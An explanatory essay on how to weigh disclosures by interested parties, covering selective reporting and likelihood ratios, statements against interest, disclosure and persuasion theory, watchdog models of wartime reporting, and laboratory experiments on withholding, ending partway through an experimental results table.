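# How far to trust disclosures by interested parties, and what checks they need

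## What an interested disclosure is and how it can mislead

Organisations publish a great deal about themselves. A company releases its accounts and product test results, a government at war announces its own losses and the enemy's, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer describes how it tested a new model for dangerous behaviour. Outsiders often have little else to go on, because the organisation ran the tests and holds the records. The organisation also stands to gain or lose by what outsiders conclude. Deciding how much weight to give such accounts is an old problem in the law of evidence and a newer one in statistics, economics and the philosophy of science.

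An *interested party* is a person or organisation that gains or loses depending on what the audience believes. A *disclosure* is information that a party releases about its own conduct, products or knowledge. Most disclosures come from interested parties, since most organisations care about their reputation, so readers cannot decide whether to believe a disclosure just from knowing that its source has an interest.

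The phrase "competing interests" covers two different situations. In medical journals it usually means that one party has an interest that could make it less candid, as when a researcher owns shares in the company whose drug is on trial. A 2009 Institute of Medicine report, published by the National Academies, defined a conflict of interest of this kind as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence on professional judgment. The definition concerns risk, so a person can have a conflict without having done anything wrong. The interest doesn't have to be financial either. The passage that Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* quotes from the report also names professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends, family or students.

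But "competing interests" can also mean that parties with opposed interests each publish, as when two armies count the losses in the same battle. Each then has a motive to reveal what the other leaves out. The essayist and AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that courts rely on this, since either the prosecution or the defence has a reason to present any given piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two answers, but much worse when it has many sides.

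Rivals in one respect may be allies in another. In December 1953 the heads of six large American tobacco companies agreed on a joint campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The companies competed for the same smokers, but their interests were not opposed on this question, so their shared message was not agreement between opponents. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) retell the episode in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

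### Five ways to mislead

A company that makes bicycle helmets and publishes its crash tests can mislead by *fabrication*, such as reporting a test it never ran or changing a number, or by *omission*, such as publishing the passes and withholding the failures. Omission includes *selective publication*, in which a party releases some true results or documents and withholds others because of what they show. The reason for withholding is part of the definition, so a government that withholds a file to protect an informant has not published selectively, though a reader who sees only that the file is missing may not be able to tell the difference.

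*Framing* is arranging true statements so that they suggest something false. If every helmet on sale has to pass a certain legal test, an advertisement that promotes one helmet for passing it is accurate but misleading. Psychologists call the deliberate form paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, as distinct from lying and from passively omitting relevant facts.

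The company can also mislead by *choosing what to measure*. It might test straight-on impacts, which its helmets handle well, and never test glancing ones. This differs from omission because the company has no unfavorable result to withhold, so a later search of its files would not uncover one.

Finally, a disclosure can mislead through *honest error that happens to flatter* the company. A sensor reads low, so the helmets look safer than they are, and the engineers believe the figures. People tend to recheck the sensor after a disappointing reading but may not after a pleasing one, so the errors that remain can favor the company without anybody intending it.

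A disclosure can mislead through omission, framing or the choice of what to measure even when every sentence in it is true. Fabrication and honest error introduce false statements, and differ only in what the party believed. Someone who checks each sentence against the underlying records can therefore catch an invented test or a misread sensor and still approve an account that misleads throughout. An *independent audit* is an examination by someone whom the audited party cannot choose, dismiss or silence. It has to cover what is missing from the disclosure as well as whether what is there is correct.

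Weatherall and his co-authors built a computer model of the tobacco campaign to find out how far true statements alone can mislead people. In it, a group of scientists compares a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. They run honest experiments and share the results. Policy makers, who begin sceptical of the new treatment, listen to some of the scientists and also to a propagandist, who passes on only those genuine results in which the new treatment did badly by chance. Under many settings, the scientists all came to believe correctly that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was not. The policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the gap between the treatments was wide, and when each experiment was large enough that few results went the wrong way. Weatherall and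 colleagues conclude that propagandists can mislead the public without outright fraud, and that fraud is riskier than selecting real results.

In another version, the propagandist has a budget for experiments and can mislead readers by choosing how to divide the trials into studies. Suppose a new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and the budget covers 1,000 trials. A single study of 1,000 would show a success rate below one half less than once in a thousand attempts, so the propagandist would almost certainly have nothing to publish against the treatment. If the propagandist instead runs 1,000 studies of one trial each, about 450 will be failures. These are all real results from an unbiased procedure, but a reader who sees only them will think the treatment never works.

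The policy makers in this model naively treat a result from the propagandist exactly as they treat one from a scientist, and they may count the same study twice when it reaches them from both. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but left the general pattern in place. A more careful reader would ask how the propagandist chose these results and adjust for the answer.

### The same report under three reporting rules

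A *reporting rule* is the policy, stated or hidden, by which a party decides what to publish. The rule affects the *likelihood ratio*, the usual measure of how strongly a report supports a claim. This ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds of the claim by this ratio gives the odds one should assign after seeing the report. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

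Suppose a good helmet passes each test with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.5, and the test results are independent. Readers know the maker ran ten tests, but the maker publishes three passes and says nothing about the other seven.

If the maker named those three tests before running any, and would have published the results whatever happened, each pass is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable for a good helmet as for a bad one. Three passes give a ratio of 1.8 cubed, or about 5.8. If the maker instead looked at all ten results and picked any three passes, the ratio drops to about 1.06. A good helmet is practically certain to pass at least three tests, and a bad one is still very likely to, because 968 of the 1,024 equally probable sequences of passes and failures contain three passes or more. If the maker's policy is to publish every pass, the other seven tests failed. Each failure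 is a fifth as probable for a good helmet as for a bad one, so the ratio is 1.8 cubed times 0.2 to the seventh power, or about 0.00007.

| Reporting rule | Chance of the report if the helmet is good | Chance if it is bad | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the helmet is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests fixed in advance | 0.729 | 0.125 | 5.8 | 85% |
| Any three passes, picked afterwards | over 0.999 | 0.945 | 1.06 | 51% |
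| Every pass | 0.000009 | 0.117 | 0.00007 | under 0.01% |

So the same three true sentences can be fair evidence for the helmet, next to no evidence, or close to proof against it, and readers rarely know which rule the maker followed. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the maker fixed the three tests beforehand or picked them afterwards should use a ratio of about 1.6, far closer to 1.06 than to 5.8. The ratio is this low because three passes are themselves a small sign of picking, since a maker who picks afterwards can nearly always find three passes, while one who committed beforehand sometimes cannot.

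Yudkowsky's post is a well-known informal statement of the idea. It describes a salesman who may legally leave things out but may not say anything false. The post also gives an example with a coin that has a two-to-one bias towards either heads or tails. Somebody flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had chosen those three flips beforehand, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. Yudkowsky argues that a listener should therefore update on the fact that a speaker with a particular reporting policy announced these heads, not just on the fact that the coin landed heads.

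A *disclosure rule* is a binding requirement on what a party must publish or report, to whom and when, such as a requirement to register drug trials before they begin. It stops the party from choosing its own reporting rule. Readers can also press a party to disclose without any law. If they take silence as bad news, eventually every party except the one with the worst news prefers to disclose, which economists call *unraveling*.

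Selected evidence can still be informative. If the helmet maker had looked at all ten results and picked nine passes to publish, the likelihood ratio would be about 69, because a bad helmet very rarely passes nine or more tests out of ten. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the report would have been to produce if the claim were false. Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any argument one dislikes because somebody selected it. Someone who already knows the subject well has little reason to suppose that an opponent's selective case hides favourable facts they have not heard.

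English courts once refused to hear interested witnesses at all. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows the Lord Chancellor ridiculing the results in March 1842. A witness with one shilling directly at stake could not testify, but an only son who would almost certainly inherit an estate worth £20,000 or £30,000 a year could testify in his father's lawsuit, because his interest was only very probable. Lord Denman, who had brought in a bill to end the exclusion, held that courts should hear everyone and let the jury judge what the evidence was worth. The UK Parliament's *Evidence Act 1843* adopted this approach, leaving whoever decided the case to judge how credible the witnesses were. Lord Campbell supported the reform but wanted the litigants themselves kept from testifying. As an arbitrator he had sometimes examined the parties to a dispute and had always regretted it, because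 people who swear on their own behalf tend to say what serves them best.

### When a second report adds anything

A reader who doubts one account will look for another that agrees with it. *Corroboration* is agreement from a source whose errors and interests are independent of the first's. Without that independence, the second account may add no evidence.

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann give a simple model of a source whose reliability readers do not know. The source is either fully reliable and reports the truth, or fully unreliable, in which case its report is favourable with some fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. Two sources are independent if, once a reader knows whether the claim is true, learning one source's report does not change the probability that the other's is favourable.

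Suppose half of all interested parties are reliable sources and the other half always report good news. If a favourable claim is true, any source will report good news. If it is false, only an unreliable source will, which has a probability of one half, so a single favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 2. A second report from the same source leaves the ratio at 2, because a source that always reports good news will do so again. A favourable report from an independent source raises the ratio to 4, because both reports can be wrong only if both sources are unreliable, which has a probability of one quarter. Likelihood ratios multiply in this way when the sources' errors are independent, but not when the errors have a common cause.

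Bovens and Hartmann stress that this does not always hold. If unreliable sources answer at random, a second favourable answer from the same source adds some evidence, because two such answers are less likely than one to occur by chance. It can even add more than a favourable answer from a second, independent source. Suppose only a tenth of sources are reliable and the rest give a favourable answer one time in ten. Two favourable answers from the same source then have a likelihood ratio of about 12, against 4.5 for one each from two independent sources, because consistency is strong evidence that the source is reliable.

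An interested party is unlikely to be unreliable in that way, though, because its errors run in one direction. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, changed the model so that unreliable sources have a systematic bias, and found that two fully independent sources then always support a claim more strongly than one source heard twice. However, Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, describes a further model in which reliable sources sometimes err and unreliable ones are biased towards a sponsor's interests, and some of the exceptions return. For most interested disclosures, the presumption in favour of a separate source looks sound, but it has no general proof.

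The original model also implies that a second favourable report can lower a reader's confidence in a claim. This can happen when readers hardly trust the source and expect it to report favourably whether or not it knows anything. If the source announces success on one weak test of the claim and then on a different weak test, the second announcement can reduce confidence because it makes the reader surer that the source approves of everything.

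Independence also comes in degrees. Landes gives the example of witnesses who belong to one family or who stood next to each other during the event. A newspaper story based on a company's press release adds almost nothing to it. Two companies that use the same laboratory share its mistakes, and if they are in the same industry they may also share a motive, as the tobacco companies did.

### Statements against interest

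A party's interest is usually a reason to doubt what it says, but it is a reason to believe a *statement against interest*, an admission that harms the party making it. American federal courts generally refuse hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, allows an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it true.

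The exception follows from the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a statement is to be made if it is true with how likely it is to be made if it is false. A company has a reason to announce that its helmets are safe whether or not they are, so the announcement is weak evidence of safety. It has no such reason to announce a defect that does not exist. An admission can still be mistaken, because people also misperceive and misremember things to their own disadvantage, but it is much less likely to be a deliberate lie.

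Only the damaging words deserve that extra credit. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted to transporting the drugs and told a federal agent that they belonged to Fredel Williamson. When Harris refused to testify, the trial judge let the agent repeat the whole account, and the jury convicted Williamson. The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that the exception covers only remarks that individually incriminate the speaker, and that the rest of a confession does not qualify just because it accompanies them. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote, adding that truths which incriminate the speaker can be especially persuasive. Harris had mixed the two in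 his first account, which included a note from a Cuban supplier and a delivery to a dumpster, and he later retracted both details.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with three colleagues, went further and would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs in the trunk, so a denial was unlikely to succeed. By admitting a part in the crime while pointing to Williamson as the man in charge, he gave up almost nothing and improved his chances of a lighter sentence. The admission appeared to hurt him but may, on balance, have helped him.

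Organisations can make the same calculation. A company that admits a small fault shortly before a regulator announces it loses little more than it would have lost anyway, and it may persuade readers that the rest of its account is equally frank. Readers can judge an admission by comparing the harm it did to the party with the harm silence would have done. If the facts were about to come out, or if the admission shifts blame onto someone else or draws attention away from a larger fault, the party might well have made it for its own benefit, and the admission deserves less credit.

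Since an amendment took effect on 1 December 2024, American judges deciding whether to admit such a statement in a criminal case must weigh any evidence that supports or undermines it (American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*). The committee that drafted the amendment gave the example of a person who confesses to a crime for which someone else is on trial. The judge must consider, among other things, whether any evidence places the person who confessed near the scene.

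## When theory says interested parties will tell the truth

Readers can sometimes learn the whole truth from a party they do not trust, without a disclosure rule or any investigation of their own. This can happen when the party can hide facts but not fake them. The economist Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result by essentially the same reasoning and credited Grossman with it.

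### Unraveling step by step

Suppose bicycle helmets come in five qualities, numbered 1 to 5, and each is equally common. Every maker knows its helmet's quality and can publish a certificate that proves it, at no cost. A maker can stay silent, but it cannot publish a false certificate. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so a helmet they expect to be a 4 sells for 4.

If every maker stays silent, buyers expect the average quality and pay 3. Makers of qualities 4 and 5 can get more by publishing, so they do. Buyers realise that the makers who are still silent must have helmets of quality 1, 2 or 3, so the price of an uncertified helmet falls to 2. Makers of quality 3 now do better by publishing. That leaves qualities 1 and 2, so the price falls to 1.5 and makers of quality 2 publish as well. Makers of quality 1 gain nothing from a certificate, but buyers can infer their quality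 anyway, because nobody else would stay silent.

Buyers who can follow this reasoning will pay 1 for any uncertified helmet from the start, so every maker with something better will publish at once, without going through these rounds. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing what they do while everyone else carries on as before.

Milgrom's version is more general. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report them exactly, report them vaguely or withhold them, as long as nothing in the report is false. The buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with the report. If the salesman says the product "meets or exceeds" some standard, the buyer assumes it only just meets the standard. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the buyer. In another possible outcome,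 the buyer decides to ignore the salesman, and the salesman never reports anything useful. Milgrom rules this out as unreasonable, since a buyer who did receive a precise and relevant report would want to act on it.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few results. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer misses some information but is not misled. The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' tobacco model went wrong because they did not allow for this kind of selection.

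The full result requires many assumptions to hold together. The maker must know the quality, and buyers must know that the maker knows it. The maker must be able to prove the quality at no cost and be unable to fake the proof. Buyers must notice when something is missing, know which way the maker wants to push them, and assume the worst when the maker is silent, and makers must expect them to do so. There must be a worst possible quality at which the process ends. The facts must also already exist, so that the maker chooses only whether to reveal them, not which tests to run. Milgrom says explicitly that one of these assumptions is strong, since it means the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

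### Where the process stops

Publishing usually has drawbacks, since tests cost money and a detailed disclosure can help competitors. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that these drawbacks keep some information private, because a silent party may have bad news or just middling news that isn't worth publishing.

Suppose a certificate costs the helmet maker 0.75. Unraveling begins as before, but it stops when the price of an uncertified helmet reaches 1.5. A maker of quality 2 that published would receive 2 and keep 1.25, which is less than 1.5, so it stays silent. The stopping point can depend on what buyers initially expected. If they had assumed that only the worst makers hide, they would have paid 1 for an uncertified helmet, and the maker of quality 2 would have published.

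When disclosure costs money, there may also be too much of it. Makers in the example receive 3 on average whether or not anybody publishes, because certificates only move money from the makers of worse helmets to the makers of better ones. Makers as a group would therefore save money if nobody bought a certificate. Milgrom's later survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), examines whether sellers will do too little or too much testing and reporting when both are costly.

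Another accounting theorist, Ronald Dye (1985), considered readers who are unsure whether the party has the information. Suppose half of all helmet makers never learned the quality of their helmets and cannot prove their ignorance. These makers have to stay silent, and their helmets have an average quality of 3. If the informed makers of qualities 1 and 2 also stay silent, then seven of every ten makers are silent, of whom five are ignorant, one has quality 1 and one has quality 2. Their average quality is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.57. Quality 3 makers can get a higher price than that by publishing, but quality 2 makers cannot, so makers of qualities 1 and 2 never publish. The ignorant makers also receive only 2.57, although their helmets are worth 3 on average.

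Less ignorance than this is enough to stop the process. In the example, makers of quality 2 hide if more than one maker in six is uninformed, and makers of quality 1 hide if any makers are uninformed.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) extends Dye's argument to parties with many kinds of preferences, and proves that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when only the party knows whether it is informed. Its opening example is Alberto Gonzales, the US Attorney General, who testified to the Senate in 2007 about his dismissal of nine federal prosecutors. In a hearing of about four hours, he answered 64 times that he could not recall. Senators could not tell whether he had really forgotten, and his motives are still unclear.

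A rule that requires every party to run a test, and lets outsiders see that it did, would make it harder to plead ignorance. But some tests are inconclusive, so if outsiders know only that a test took place, a party with a bad result can still act as if its test had been inconclusive.

Hummel and colleagues also show that full disclosure breaks down if the news could be bad without limit, even when readers know that the party is informed, because readers then have no lowest value to assign to silence. What silence implies also depends on the party's aims. A helmet maker always wants buyers to think better of the helmet, so its silence suggests bad news. If a party has other preferences and readers are unsure what it knows, the model can produce an equilibrium in which the party hides extreme facts at both ends of the range and discloses only moderate ones. Readers who assumed that silence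 meant bad news would then often be wrong.

Readers must also be suspicious enough of silence, which the laboratory experiments test. Suppose half of the buyers never ask why a certificate is missing and pay 3 for any uncertified helmet, while the other half infer lower quality and pay 1.5. A maker of quality 2 can then expect 2.25 on average by staying silent, which is more than the 2 it would get by publishing, so it has no reason to disclose even though half of the buyers are sceptical.

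### When the party chooses the test

The most troublesome assumption may be that the facts already exist. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) studied a party that does not yet know the truth and chooses how to test for it. The party must publish the results fully and truthfully, and the audience knows exactly how the test works.

Suppose 30 of every 100 new helmet designs are good, and a shop will stock a design only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The shop stocks nothing if there is no test, and the 30 good designs if there is a perfect one. The maker can do better by choosing a lenient test that passes all 30 good designs and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A design that passes then has an even chance of being good, so the shop stocks all 60. The shop has seen every result and interpreted it correctly, but half the designs it stocks are bad, and it is no better off than if it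 had stocked none.

This is the theoretical version of misleading people by choosing what to measure.

The shop might learn more if the maker already knows which designs are good, because the maker's choice of test can then be revealing. Skreta and Koessler (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, point out that customers can draw conclusions when a seller picks a procedure that is unlikely to find faults, or leaves some features untested. A maker with an excellent helmet would be happy to use a strict test, so a lenient one looks suspicious. Skreta and Koessler prove that the unraveling outcome remains an equilibrium even when an informed party can choose any test. But it may not be the only equilibrium. When the audience has just two options, such as stocking a helmet or not, they find that the test an uninformed party would have chosen is often an equilibrium for an informed one too.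 The maker of a good helmet gains nothing from a stricter test if its helmet always passes the lenient one.

### Rivals who know the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It assumes that the parties can prove what they report. If the reader is sophisticated and well informed, one party may be enough. Such a reader knows what kinds of facts the party could hold and what it wants, and asks why it has left something out. Unraveling then brings out the information without a rival.

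If the reader lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough either. The most important exception for interested disclosures is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose naive buyers who have heard nothing about a helmet guess that its quality is 3 and pay 3 for it. The maker and a competitor both know the helmet's quality and can prove it, and the competitor wants buyers to think badly of it. The maker publishes if the quality is 4 or 5, and the competitor publishes if it is 1 or 2. If it is 3, neither gains by publishing, but the buyers' guess is already right. The buyers never have to think about anybody's motives, because whenever their guess is wrong, one of the two parties gains by correcting it.

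Competition can also protect a naive reader who is trying to advance the parties' welfare, as an arbitrator might. If hiding a fact would lead the reader to a worse decision for the parties as a whole, at least one of them would be worse off and so has a reason to reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings the reader needs both competing parties and sophisticated scepticism.

Rivals protect against concealment only when their interests conflict over the particular fact being hidden, and the tobacco companies' interests did not conflict over cancer. Rivals must also know the facts and be able to prove them, so a rumour about a failed crash test is not enough for a competitor to expose it.

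Later, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) found that adding rivals tends to produce more information when the parties choose their own tests. Each party can add to what the others reveal but cannot take away from it, so a party that would gain from readers knowing more can always run the extra test. The paper considers three ways of increasing competition (breaking up collusion, adding more parties and making their interests less alike) and finds that none of them makes the set of possible outcomes less informative overall.

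An exception sometimes arises because more competition and less competition reveal different things, so that neither outcome contains all the information in the other. The parties can then get stuck in what Gentzkow and Kamenica describe as a form of coordination failure, and the reader may be worse off than with fewer parties. The main result also assumes that tests cost nothing and that each party can run any test it can think of, including one designed to fit together with a rival's.

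*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies parties who commission their tests independently, as opposing lobbyists might when each pays for an expert report on a climate bill. One side's gain is the other's loss. In nearly all such cases, the reader learns the whole truth in every equilibrium, however many parties there are. Either side can always reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get if the reader knew the truth, and because the game is zero-sum, neither can get more.

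This result can fail if the parties have only a very limited set of tests, and competition can then reduce the information that readers get. A version of it still holds when each party has just one kind of test but can repeat it as often as it likes, much as a drug company might choose only the size of a clinical trial. Ravindran and Cui also list earlier models in which competition increases disclosure, including that of Milgrom and Roberts, and others in which competition reduces it, by Navin Kartik and colleagues (2017) and by Winand Emons and Claude Fluet (2019).

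Competition between interested parties can help even when information is costly to gather. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) found that two advocates with opposed interests then do better than one unbiased investigator. But the most favourable results assume that rivals have free access to powerful tests. An army cannot freely inspect its enemy's hospitals, and a company can rarely test a competitor's product before its release. The theory gives a reason to value opposed sources, but it doesn't guarantee that two of them will reveal everything.

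### Claims that nobody can verify

The argument so far assumes that parties cannot fake their evidence. If any helmet maker could claim a quality of 5 at no cost and with no risk, all of them would, and buyers would go back to paying 3. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such free, uncheckable claims can still carry some information if the two sides' interests are close enough, but only in broad categories.

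Suppose a mayor knows how badly a flood damaged the town. Damage is measured from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely. The mayor wants the national government to believe the damage was 10 points worse than it was, and the government knows this. The government can't rely on an exact figure from the mayor, because if it believed the figure, the mayor would add 10 points, and if it subtracted 10 to compensate, the mayor would add 20.

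But the mayor can credibly report whether the damage was above or below 30. The government will then assume the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65. When the true figure is exactly 30, the mayor would like the government to believe 40, which is 25 points from both estimates, so the mayor is indifferent between them. Below 30 the mayor prefers the estimate of 15, and above 30 the estimate of 65, so the mayor has no reason to misreport. Splitting the scale into more than two ranges would not be credible in this case. If the mayor wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even a report of whether the damage was above or below some cutoff would carry no information.

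Most disclosures by interested parties are further from the truth-telling case than this. If a company wants the best possible reputation whatever the facts, its interests never match its readers', so its assurances carry no information unless somebody might check them. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) makes the same point about politicians, who would like to rely on what lobbyists know without the effort of verifying it. If the politician never tries to verify, the lobbyist has no incentive to be truthful.

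### What a lie has to cost

Checking can make honesty pay without catching every lie. Let *G* be what a party gains from a lie that nobody detects, *L* what it loses if somebody does, and *p* the probability of detection, with both amounts measured against telling the truth. The expected loss from lying is *pL* and the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G*, so honesty pays when

*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*.

If checkers detect half of all lies, a penalty equal to the gain from lying is enough. If they detect one in five, the penalty must be at least four times the gain, and if they detect one in twenty, at least nineteen times.

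In practice, penalties are limited. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, and an official about to retire may have little to lose. If the most a liar can lose is twice what the lie would gain, checkers must detect at least a third of lies to deter them, whatever penalty the law sets.

The probability of being caught also depends on how the party misleads. Auditors catch invented results more easily than omitted ones, so the same penalty could deter fabrication but leave selective publication profitable.

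The checker's own motives also affect *p*. An auditor paid by the company it audits may prefer not to find anything. Researchers tackled this problem in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Even a checker without such a conflict may stop looking once everybody is honest. Suppose an investigation costs a watchdog 1, always uncovers a lie if there is one, and brings a reward of 10 only when it does. The watchdog will investigate only if it thinks at least one account in ten is false. If parties lie less often than that, it stops investigating, and lying becomes safe again. In equilibrium, one account in ten is false. A heavier penalty for lying does not change that rate, but lets the watchdog investigate less often. Getting below one in ten requires making investigations cheaper or rewarding the watchdog for confirming true accounts as well as exposing false ones.

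### Governments and watchdogs in wartime

Gibilisco and Steinberg (2023), in *Strategic Reporting*, model this problem for governments at war. They call violence illegitimate if potential supporters would find it unacceptable, as with the killing of civilians. The government knows whether an act of violence was illegitimate, and either admits it or carries on as if nothing had happened. A watchdog group then decides how hard to investigate. A more thorough investigation takes more resources but is more likely to find proof. An observer, who could represent local civilians or voters at home, decides how much to support the government after its report and again after the investigation.

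The observer withdraws some support if violence was illegitimate, and further support if there was a cover-up. The watchdog benefits from publishing proof of what happened, whatever the proof shows, and benefits more from exposing a cover-up because that can attract donors.

The model has three equilibria, and which one applies depends on the circumstances. In the truthful equilibrium, the government admits every illegitimate act. In the never-admit-fault equilibrium, it admits none. In the partially truthful equilibrium, it admits some and conceals others, at a rate that makes admission and concealment equally beneficial to it. Governments are more truthful when they care more about later support than immediate support and when the observer strongly dislikes cover-ups.

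The inspection inequality applies here too, but the timing makes lying more attractive. Suppose the government values early and late support equally and the observer believes its denials. If the watchdog misses a lie, the government avoids losing support for the violence in both periods. If the watchdog exposes the lie, the government keeps its early support but later loses support for both the violence and the cover-up. When the watchdog finds proof a third of the time, the government does better by being honest only if the observer punishes a cover-up at least five times as heavily as the violence itself.

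Suppose 20 of 100 acts of violence are illegitimate. Suppose also that the observer punishes a cover-up three times as heavily as the violence, early and late support are equally valuable, and the watchdog gets three-fifths as much for confirming an honest account as for exposing a cover-up. Gibilisco and Steinberg's equations then give these averages.

| Cost of investigating | Equilibrium | Illegitimate acts the government admits | Illegitimate acts the watchdog documents |
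|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Truthful | 20 | 12 |
| Three times as high | Partially truthful | 5 | 4 |
| Six times as high | Never admits fault | 0 | 2 |

When investigations become more expensive, the watchdog investigates less and documents fewer acts. The government is then less likely to get caught, so it conceals more. Both records get worse, but under the conditions Gibilisco and Steinberg set out, the government's gets worse faster. In the table, the official record is more complete than the watchdog's when investigation is cheap and less complete when it is expensive.

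A researcher comparing several wars would therefore tend to find that the two sources undercount in the same places, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A government and a watchdog may have opposed interests and no contact with each other, yet both may report few civilian deaths because the area is dangerous or closed to investigators. Combining their lists will do little to correct the undercount.

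But the correlation comes from differences in the cost of investigation, and other differences can have the opposite effect. If the observer dislikes cover-ups more, a partially truthful government admits more. The watchdog then has fewer cover-ups to expose, so it puts in less effort and documents less, and its record gets worse as the government's improves. Whether the errors in the two records are correlated across real wars depends on which of these differences is larger, and a theoretical model can't settle that.

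Government records can also mislead researchers who want to know how much support a government loses by killing civilians. Comparing support after the government admits illegitimate violence with support after it does not will underestimate the loss if people suspect that some denials are false. They then withhold some support after every denial, including the true ones, which shrinks the gap between the two cases. The error is greatest when people care most about such violence, because the government then has the most to hide.

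In the model, a government that does not yet know what its forces will do can be worst off with watchdogs of middling strength. If investigation is easy, the government tells the truth and the observer believes its denials. If investigation is very difficult, the government conceals everything and rarely gets caught. In between, watchdogs expose some cover-ups but are too weak to keep the government honest, so it suffers the exposures without gaining the observer's trust. This result requires the government to be averse to risk, meaning that a fall in support hurts it more than an equal rise helps. A small improvement in press freedom or freedom of information laws could therefore leave such a government worse off, even if a large one would benefit it, which gives it a reason to resist gradual reform.

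Gibilisco and Steinberg apply this to the war between India and Maoist rebels known as Naxalites. Under a 2005 security law in the state of Chhattisgarh, people convicted of contacting suspected rebels faced six years in prison, which made investigation far more dangerous. In the model, if the burden of investigating rises enough, a government can go from partial honesty to admitting nothing and be better off. Several groups still went to Chhattisgarh from 2007 onward, and their lists of violent incidents differed substantially from the one that Gibilisco and Steinberg treat as the government's.

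The other case is the American programme of drone strikes outside active war zones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a well-funded watchdog, published its first list of casualties in 2011. The Obama administration later issued official summaries for 2009 to 2015 and for 2016, each giving a single overall estimate of civilian deaths. Independent investigators all counted more civilian deaths than the administration admitted. The shift from silence to partial admission fits the model, because an effective watchdog had appeared, and Obama had won his last election and may have been thinking about his legacy.

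The model predicts that a popular government will generally be less honest, because it can better withstand getting caught. But the administration began reporting deaths when Obama's approval was relatively high. Gibilisco and Steinberg suggest that his concern for his legacy outweighed the effect of his popularity, but they have no separate measure of that concern. The case is therefore weak evidence for the model, and they say that they use both cases to motivate it, not to test it.

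The model also assumes that the watchdog never invents evidence and never picks which findings to publish. Gibilisco and Steinberg argue that a group caught fabricating would lose its reputation and its funding, and they warn against applying the model to partisan news organisations that select what they report. They also assume that the government knows what its own forces did. A government that was unsure might admit to wrongdoing that had not happened, rather than risk being accused of a cover-up later.

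## Laboratory experiments on withholding and on how readers respond

Outsiders rarely learn what a government or company withheld, so they can't easily check whether people withhold information and draw conclusions as the theory assumes. Experimenters can check this because they choose the facts, give them to one player and see what another player concludes.

### Hiding a number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) turned the unraveling argument into a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to a receiver or sends a blank message. The sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number and can choose half values, such as 2.5.

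The receiver earns 110 − 20|number − guess|^1.4 points, so an exact guess earns 110, one that is off by one earns 90, and one that is off by two earns about 57. The sender earns 110 − 20(5 − guess)^1.4 points whatever the number is, so the sender gains 110 if the receiver guesses 5 and loses about 29 if the receiver guesses 1. In theory, senders show every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers who see a blank guess 1.

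Jin and colleagues found that senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld a number, so senders correctly expected to gain by withholding.

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran the same game without feedback for 30 rounds at the University of Nottingham, along with a version that had two rival senders. The 173 players were mostly undergraduates.

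| | One sender | Two rival senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who showed a 1 | 7% | 9% |
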